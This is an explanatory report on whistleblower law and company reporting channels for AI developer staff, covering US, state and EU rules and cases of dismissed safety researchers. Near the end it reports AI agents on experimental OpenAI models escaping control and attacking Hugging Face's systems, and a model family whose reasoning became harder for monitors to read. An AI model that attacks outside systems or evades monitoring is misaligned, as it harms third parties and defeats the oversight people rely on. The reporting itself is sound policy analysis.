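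The third weakness is that S. 1792 does not mention taking back equity. Much of the pay at private developers is in equity that staff can sell only when the company allows it. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might treat the equity's value as too speculative to compensate. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of employment "or post-employment," which gives a worker a reasonable argument that it covers equity as well. But they are right that Congress could settle the matter with one sentence, and a worker deciding whether to risk most of her savings would want it to.

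### Progress in Congress

S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, describes a letter from 22 groups urging the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to Policy Soup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. In June, Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither version becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

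In mid-2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a rival discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal system of safety reporting and outside audits. Its whistleblower section would protect only people who report a violation of federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers this protection nearly worthless to most AI staff, because California already protects the same reports. Trahan's office has signaled that it might fix the problem in a later draft.

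### Overriding the state laws

The same draft would suspend for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but it exempts generally applicable laws. Even commentators who read the suspension narrowly expect it to displace SB 53, and Bullock thinks a court would probably read it more broadly.

The override would almost certainly leave California's Section 1102.5 in place, because it is a general law. An employee could still use it to report a breach of the new federal reporting rules, many of which copy SB 53. But she would probably lose the anonymous channel and the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. California could argue that the whistleblower chapter regulates employment and not the development of models, but this argument might well fail because the chapter applies only to frontier developers.

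In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump had already told the Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. That month a coalition of whistleblower groups, including Transparency International U.S. (2025), wrote to oppose any federal override, which they warned would eliminate state safety standards for AI. Whistleblowers need those standards because a breach of one is a violation they can report.

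Congress has gone back and forth on whether federal law should override state AI laws. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would do so, while also imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December, three other proposals had left stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026): the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. All three would set up a federal regulator able to block dangerous models.

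Such a regulator could help whistleblowers even under a bill that didn't mention them. If a model had to meet a binding safety standard before release, releasing one that failed would be illegal, and an employee in California could report it under section 1102.5. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies, so an engineer could take her claim to someone nearby who could test it. The Air Force had officials at Marietta, however, and they never looked into Durham's fasteners.

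### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The San Francisco Public Press reported after the signing that New York would rely on its existing law, rather than the act, to protect workers. Three months before the signing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the act as protecting employees and contractors, but it linked to an early version of the bill and was apparently describing a section that legislators had since dropped.

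New York's existing law, section 740 of its Labor Law, protects most staff better than SB 53 does. It covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going outside the company, unless, for example, they fear that the employer will destroy evidence. A worker who wins can get reinstatement, lost pay and, for willful retaliation, punitive damages.

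Another advantage of relying on a general law is that an override aimed at laws on AI development would probably leave section 740 intact. The section's main limitation is geographical, because most frontier developers employ far more people in California than in New York.

### The European Union

The EU did not write a separate whistleblower law for AI either. Its Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of that Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun a year earlier, so for twelve months someone could report a breach of those duties and not be protected by the Directive. National law, or another EU rule on a subject such as product safety or privacy, might still have protected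 them.

The Directive covers only breaches, so reports of dangers that are legal again seem to go unprotected. The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which include serious threats to public health and safety. A developer that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law, in which case an employee who reports the danger is reporting a breach. The Directive also counts as a breach conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

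It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation for a whistleblower's report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 does not extend protection to them, because both partners in a San Francisco Bay Area couple often work in AI and a company could retaliate against one for what the other reported.

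Under the Directive, a whistleblower may go first to her employer or directly to the authorities. She may also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects reports to the press. If her employer penalizes her after she reports, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves it had other grounds. The Directive requires full compensation and forbids contracts that waive these rights, but national law determines the details, including whether she gets her job back.

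The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to send information and documents in any official EU language, without giving their names. Through an encrypted inbox, the Office can ask them follow-up questions and report its progress. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information from developers and fine them for breaches, so reports can go to an office with the power to investigate.

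An engineer in San Francisco can send the Office a report, but doing so does not give her a European employment claim. If her American employer dismisses her in California, she will most likely have to rely on American law, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients it covers. The Directive mainly helps people who work in the EU. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU, and the other leading Western developers do most of their research in the United States.

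| Law and status | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the Act's transparency rules | Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague able to investigate | Injunction, legal fees, other Labor Code remedies |
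| California Labor Code 1102.5, in force | All employees | Any breach of law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague able to investigate | Reinstatement, damages, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| S. 1792, in committee in July 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, mishandled substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague able to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |
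| New York Labor Law 740, in force | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | A supervisor, then usually a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages for willful retaliation |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, applicants and others; also relatives | Breaches of the AI Act, including failure to mitigate systemic risks | The employer, national authorities or the AI Office; the press in some cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |

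## Confidentiality contracts and reporting channels at AI developers

American whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to officials or inside a company, so a contract can still stop a worker from warning the public. Each developer decides who inside the company hears a concern and what happens next. An engineer who worries about a model usually has to deal with these contracts and internal procedures well before she needs legal protection.

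### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement forbids current or former employees to criticize the company. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign one that lasted for life. A former employee who signed could break the agreement just by acknowledging that it existed. According to Piper's article, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, departing employees who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

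Companies commonly offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, and those who decline are no worse off. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay for work already done. A California employment lawyer told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual," Business Insider reported.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to handle more powerful AI responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he had no assurance that he would keep any of it. But he could describe the choice in public, which colleagues who had signed could not do without breaking the agreement.

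OpenAI backed down within about a week of Vox's first article. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He also said he had not known about it (his apology appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company power over former employees' equity. His signature means he formally approved the clause, though he may not have read it.

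The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreements, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also removed those terms from its standard exit papers. It made these changes in response to press coverage, before any court or regulator had ruled on the agreements.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. Their letter said the agreements could penalize workers for taking concerns to federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which cites a Washington Post report. If so, the agreements probably broke the SEC's rule against impeding reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such reports. OpenAI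 published its internal reporting policy that October.

Meta has enforced a contract of this kind. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir called *Careless People*. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI developers on safety, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, with a $50,000 fine per breach. At a public event in London in November 2025, she made a show of staying silent whenever the conversation came near Facebook. Her dispute is not mainly about AI, but an AI researcher bound by the same clause would face the same fines.

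### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. They also asked AI companies for four commitments, which the companies have met to very different degrees.

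The signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop punishing critics through their equity. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely done this. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of developers, Anthropic said its agreements contained no terms that could deter disclosures about safety. OpenAI said it used non-disparagement terms only where the company and the employee had both agreed not to criticize each other. OpenAI and Google kept confidentiality clauses that limit what staff can say in public but allow reports to regulators and inside the company.

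The letter also asked for an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Anonymous reporting lines have become common, and California now requires large frontier developers to have one. But reports through these lines usually go to the company's own staff, and OpenAI's published policy does not name any independent expert body to receive them.

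Another request was for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has such a culture.

Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Companies have largely not met this demand. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists media leaks as misconduct and mentions protection for going to the press only in its appendix for the European Union. In the survey, OpenAI claimed to protect external disclosures fully. The question gave journalists as an example of a recipient, but OpenAI's explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. Companies have a reason to resist the demand, since it would let each employee decide when other channels had failed. The EU's Whistleblower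 Directive avoids this problem by specifying when public disclosures are protected.

### Where an internal report goes

By June 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic had published whistleblowing policies, and Anthropic's covered only breaches of its safety framework. For the other three developers, the table relies on codes of conduct, safety frameworks and answers to the 2025 survey.

| Developer | Published policy | Who receives a safety concern | Anonymous reports | Route to the board | Protection from retaliation |
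|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024; expanded January 2026 | Compliance, if ordinary discussion fails | Yes, with two-way messages | If Compliance escalates the concern | Retaliation banned; offenders can lose their jobs |
| Anthropic | Partial, since December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Yes, through an outside supplier's system | Both named recipients are executives | Retaliation banned for reports about the safety framework |
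| Google DeepMind | No; Google's general code of conduct is public | Several offices, including ethics, compliance and legal | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account | Code bans retaliation |
| Meta | No; AI protocol in development in spring 2026 | Internal governance staff, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Planned | None described | Planned for reports in good faith |
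| xAI | No | A manager, human resources or the legal department | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards | None described | Says staff have protection, but its policy lists no forbidden acts |

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. If an employee reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts to check that the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It may then take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this process "is not considered a formal investigation."

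When an engineer complains that well-informed executives have made a dangerous choice, OpenAI's review can end without anyone deciding whether she is right. She gets a proper investigation if she can show that someone intentionally broke a safety policy, because OpenAI counts that as misconduct. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the new deadlines, but OpenAI sets them only for misconduct. For safety concerns, it promises to tell the employee when the review is over.

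AIWI still judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer, with eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations wholly or partly adopted. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance, since the legal department's job is to defend the company. But the policy gives employees no appeal and does not show how independent Compliance is from executives. It also omits some of what SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates, although OpenAI may provide them in practice.

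Anthropic's policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to policies the company had not published. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits the company with publishing without being forced to by a scandal, and with promising internal and external reviews of how the policy works. But a company can rewrite its own framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near certain danger levels. Once a company withdraws a pledge, an engineer can no longer report a breach of it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels, including a general forum for safety suggestions that she can still use, but the anonymous channel is for breaches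 of the framework.

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk will receive every report made through the planned protocol. They also assign each model its risk level and decide whether to approve its release. An engineer who thinks they approved a dangerous model would therefore be complaining to them about their own decision, although Meta's internal governance staff would also see her report.

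Google described the most generous terms in the 2025 survey. It promised an outcome within 90 days and said employees could go to regulators if the company missed its deadlines. But outsiders cannot check these answers because the policies behind them are internal. xAI said its policy covered only violations of law, which leaves out most warnings about a model's future behavior. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) mentions "employee escalation" in its rules for handling incidents as one way the company might learn of a problem, but does not explain how it works.

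A company's promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no legal right unless it clearly says so, and that at-will employment terms usually leave the company free to dismiss employees. An engineer who loses her job after an internal report may therefore have to rely on a statute rather than the policy.

AIWI cites figures suggesting that internal reporting is risky. In 2021, about 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first, but people who had done so made up 95 percent of the retaliation cases the agency documented. Taken at face value, these figures imply that people who report internally first are about six times as likely to face retaliation. The two figures describe different groups, though, so the ratio is only suggestive. Part of the gap must also exist because an employer cannot punish someone for a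 report it does not know about.

### Help from outside the company

AIWI, founded in 2024, advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even internally. A lawyer can work out which laws apply and check the engineer's equity agreement for terms that let the company take shares back. AIWI refers people to lawyers who work for free and offers grants toward legal defense. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has published a guide to the rules AI developers must follow, written for their staff, which can help an engineer recognize a breach.

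AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service for people who are unsure whether their worry is justified. An employee can anonymously question independent experts she helps choose. She must not reveal confidential information, so the experts can tell her whether a type of test is adequate but can't examine her company's results.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent his organization a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies. He did not name the company.

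### Who could check a claim about a model

Durham and Fitzgerald had Proxmire, who kept holding hearings, and the GAO, which could read Lockheed's records. The closest equivalent to Proxmire today is Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to his office, Grassley has said that AI whistleblowers have come to him. Technology company staff do take concerns to Congress. In written answers to the Senate, Sattizahn (2025), one of six current and former Meta researchers who made a joint disclosure, said the group had supplied sworn declarations that Meta manipulated and deleted research on harm to its users. Meta's spokesperson called their account "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative."

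A committee can publicize such a dispute and demand documents, but it cannot test a model itself. It also cannot easily send in the GAO, which had access to Lockheed because the government was paying for the C-5. The GAO has no general right to inspect a model that a private company builds with its investors' money. Talking to Congress can also put a person's job at risk. In July 2026 Grassley received a letter alleging that Meta had dismissed two people who had cooperated with his committee.

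Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the California Attorney General's office, which receives disclosures under SB 53, announced it was hiring an AI expert. This is a sensible start, but one expert could not repeat a large developer's tests without help. Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Contractors can use this channel, though doing so does not bring them under SB 53's protection from retaliation.

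Government AI institutes have more of the technical skill. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, it gave early versions to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The British institute also saw prototype safeguards and the design of the system that monitors the model. But OpenAI provided this access by agreement, whereas the GAO had a legal right to Lockheed's records. SB 53 also probably protects an engineer who reports to the American institute, because it is a federal authority, but not one who reports to the British institute.

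Private evaluators work under tighter limits. OpenAI let some of them test a version of its model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and Google gave its testers a model with the relevant safety filters turned off. But two companies told the institute that the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI also said that outside tests finished after its own staff were widely using the model, so an engineer there might notice a danger before any outside evaluator did.

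The companies also have some control over what evaluators publish. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to release results from the testing period, and OpenAI decides what goes into its own safety report on the model. Google publishes its own summary. METR published one of its assessments of an OpenAI model and noted that the company's review had not changed its conclusions, so company review does not always distort the findings. But Lockheed, unlike OpenAI, had no right to approve what the GAO told Congress. Evaluators also choose their projects, and METR declined to assess GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it was short of staff.

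A court can force a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify, as Fitzgerald's lawyers discovered. However, a retaliation case usually starts after the engineer has suffered for reporting. She needs only a reasonable belief that her report was true, so she can win without anyone finding out whether the model was dangerous.

### Counting parts and judging risks

An inspector can check whether a part is missing by comparing the aircraft with its drawing. A second inspector should get the same answer, and neither has to predict anything. Even the wing defect was eventually measured in a ground test.

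Few claims about a model's danger can be settled this way. Suppose an engineer says that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The assessment of that danger depends on how hard testers try to draw out the model's knowledge, what the amateur already knows, whether the safeguards hold and how much risk is acceptable. If the model gives no useful help in a test, the testers may have prompted it poorly. Two competent researchers can see the same results and disagree about whether to release the model.

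The developers say much the same. Meta calls the evaluation of AI models "a nascent science" and has no fixed set of tests for every model. xAI says that it makes its final decision on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold by judging the evidence as a whole, and that exact loss-of-control scenarios are speculative. These are reasonable descriptions of the science, but they make it easy for a company to treat an engineer's warning as a difference of opinion. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. An engineer at a company without such thresholds has no equivalent of the load requirement that the C-5A's wing failed to meet.

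Many warnings contain facts that someone could check, such as whether the company ran the test it described, whether a manager removed a bad result, or whether the released model is the one the testers examined. Google told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and that its summary for that model had not mentioned them. There is no evidence that the changes made the model less safe, but Durham looked for this kind of mismatch between record and product, and anyone with access to the training logs could verify it. An engineer is more likely to be believed if she separates claims like these from her judgment of how dangerous the model is.

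### The documents an engineer can take

Like Durham, an engineer needs records to prove such a mismatch. OpenAI treats taking documents outside its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law," and lists removing internal information as a security violation. If she copies a test report, she may give the company a separate reason to dismiss her, and she may not know until much later whether a court thinks the law protected her.

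These rules also serve real security needs. A rival or a hostile government could use stolen model weights, and a detailed report on a model's abilities in biology might help someone build a weapon. Developers therefore restrict access to sensitive files and monitor attempts to move them, which also makes whistleblowers easier to trace. Engineers on Pentagon projects can face a stricter limit, since they may share classified material only with people cleared to see it.

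Federal trade-secret immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Even when it applies, it is often safer for an engineer to leave the files where they are and tell an authority which tests the company ran, when, and who has the results. The authority then has to obtain the records itself. The European AI Office can demand them, but an evaluator working under contract can see only what the developer agrees to show it.

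## What has happened to AI staff who raised safety concerns

AI developers have dismissed several people who had raised concerns, usually accusing them of mishandling information or other misconduct. Other critics kept their jobs, or resigned and suffered no known reprisal. Almost everything outsiders know about these cases comes from the two sides' statements, because very few have reached a court.

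### Google's researchers, 2020 to 2022

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. In late 2020 her managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions for complying and said she would work out a leaving date if Google refused them. She also criticized the company's treatment of women and minorities in an email to colleagues. Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the email was not what it expected from a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

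Google had said the paper was not good enough to publish. An academic conference accepted it anyway, which weakens that criticism but doesn't settle whether Gebru resigned.

Gebru's co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, then searched her own company messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of its systems. The same month, Google promised to change how it handled sensitive departures, following an internal inquiry whose findings it did not publish.

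In July 2022 Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient and had published conversations with it. Google said he had persistently broken its data security rules, and the published conversations showed that he had released internal material. Google had also reviewed and rejected his claim about LaMDA, and most researchers rejected it too. So an employer that cites a leak may be right, even when the employee sincerely believes he is exposing a wrong.

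Platformer's 2024 column *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes Gebru's departure as part of a recurring cycle. A company builds up a safety or ethics team, executives lose interest, funding runs out, and some of the staff speak out. The company then breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI fits this pattern because in May 2024 it broke up its "superalignment" team, which had studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

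### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner had worked on that team until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he gave his account of the dismissal in a long podcast interview.

He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident he sent the memo to some board members, and OpenAI reprimanded him for it. He had also declined to sign the November 2023 letter in which nearly all of OpenAI's staff called on the board to resign for removing Altman. He said the company then looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared such documents. He also said OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent the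 memo to the board.

The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that this was one side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not answered it in more than a week. In July 2024 the company told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

The same newspaper reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that the company had not told the public. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's worry about security, although OpenAI said it had dealt with the breach and informed the board before he joined. The breach doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed him. The remark about the warning would be the most damaging evidence against the company, since it would make the memo part of the reason for his dismissal, but only Aschenbrenner has described it. Neither side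 has published the planning document, which would show whether he disclosed anything confidential.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the vice president who led its product policy team. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissal in February, she had told colleagues she doubted OpenAI could keep such material away from teenagers or reliably block content involving child exploitation.

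OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false," according to a summary by KFGO, an American radio station.

Nobody outside the company has examined the accusation. Employers normally keep complaints between colleagues private, which protects everyone involved but leaves outsiders with only a charge and a denial. The order of events proves little, because a head of product policy objects to planned products as part of her job, and almost any dismissal from that post would follow some objection. It would help to know how OpenAI has handled similar complaints against executives who supported the launch.

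### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company in June 2026, along with SpaceX, which had bought it that February. He says xAI fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. Kim says he repeatedly warned the company's leaders about misinformation, bias, security holes and dangerous outputs, and questioned whether Grok's safeguards were good enough. xAI dismissed him before an internal discussion where he was due to present some of these concerns. The clearest summary of the case is iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired* (2026), which relies on reports by TechCrunch and Reuters.

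xAI had not answered the allegations in detail by mid-June, and the court had ruled on none of them. Grok certainly had problems of the kind Kim describes. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages on X, for which xAI apologized, and around the start of 2026 it produced sexualized images of real people at users' request. Those episodes make it plausible that an engineer would have raised the alarm. They don't show that Kim did so, or that his warnings cost him his job.

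If xAI dismissed Kim just before the planned discussion, he could cite the timing as evidence of retaliation, and the company will have to produce records of when and why it decided to dismiss him. None of the people dismissed from Google or OpenAI in the cases above is known to have sued, so outsiders have never seen the equivalent records.

### The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The figures come from the California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

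Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who got it from The New York Times.

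The warning looks sound in hindsight. OpenAI has said it learned of the loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In October it replayed the attack through newer monitoring software, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay suggests that better monitoring would have given OpenAI time to act, although software written after an attack has an advantage in spotting it.

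After the attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work in its offices for six days, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *OpenAI звільнила трьох дослідників безпеки ШІ через порушення правил конфіденційності* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's technical contact for the visitors, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed both men and Jasmine Wang, who co-led its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

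OpenAI said publicly that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust. The three said it gave each of them a different reason in private. Korbak said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that a guard walked him out. He wrote, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

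Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any and calls the stated reason a pretext. Wang said her offense was opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove that access when she later asked.

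According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company replied that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not say what the other violations were.

### The Signal messages

Later reports gave another reason. OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, on the encrypted messaging app Signal were set to delete themselves. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the three were suspected of leaking model designs. They say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

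The dispute may be impossible to resolve because the messages were deleted. The setting that deleted them shows that the researchers wanted privacy, but people turn it on for many reasons, and it doesn't show what they wrote. Without the messages, OpenAI may be unable to prove a leak, and the researchers have lost the evidence that could have cleared them. Greenblatt could say what they told him, but OpenAI would have little reason to take his word for it.

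OpenAI had good reason to worry about spying. On 9 October the authorities arrested another of its engineers on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. That arrest cannot explain the dismissals, which came more than a week earlier, although Free Press Journal places them after it.

### How clear the rules were

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that the company had encouraged staff to draw on independent experts. If conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, they argued, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of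 trust"* (2026).

Both descriptions could be accurate. A company can have strict written rules on confidentiality and tolerate looser habits for years, especially among researchers who are used to discussing unfinished work with colleagues elsewhere. If both are, the important question is why OpenAI enforced the rules against these three people when it did. OpenAI could answer that by showing what they did and how it had treated others who did the same, but it has published neither.

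It is also unclear which warning the three would say OpenAI punished them for. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models, known as Astra, had become harder to monitor. Researchers read this written reasoning, or "chain of thought," to catch a model planning something it should not do. The three deny being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about security concerns over the technique behind Astra. Their main defense is that they did their jobs and leaked nothing. That may well be true, but a retaliation claim would have to rest on a particular warning.

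Campaigners reached their conclusions much sooner. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported their reactions on 1 October, the day the news broke, before the researchers had given their accounts.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by the AIWI founder and two others, suggests more carefully that OpenAI contradicted itself. Two days after OpenAI signed a White House accord promising to work with an independent evaluator, it dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but a company can welcome evaluators through a controlled channel and punish staff who talk to them privately without fully contradicting itself. The article's objection is stronger in Korbak's case, because he was OpenAI's controlled channel to the evaluators.

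Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, slightly overstates the case in concluding that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did, and Koch and his co-authors point out that outside investigators uncovered at least one other incident weeks after it happened. But both incidents became public because OpenAI's agents had entered someone else's systems. When a failure stays inside a company's own network, no outside victim can report it, so the public depends much more on the staff.

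### Responses to the dismissals

The three researchers' letter asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, and protect open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. A research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

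Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. But on 16 November the company announced that METR and three other organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would begin assessments from inside its offices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for publication, disputes and conversations with employees. Formal rules on those conversations should help the next person in Korbak's position know what is allowed. They may also make the conversations more guarded, and the letter had warned against narrowing auditors' access.

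Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, describing the three as "apparent whistleblowers" and asking 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a firing offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. These are the right questions, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the two employees who warned about monitoring.

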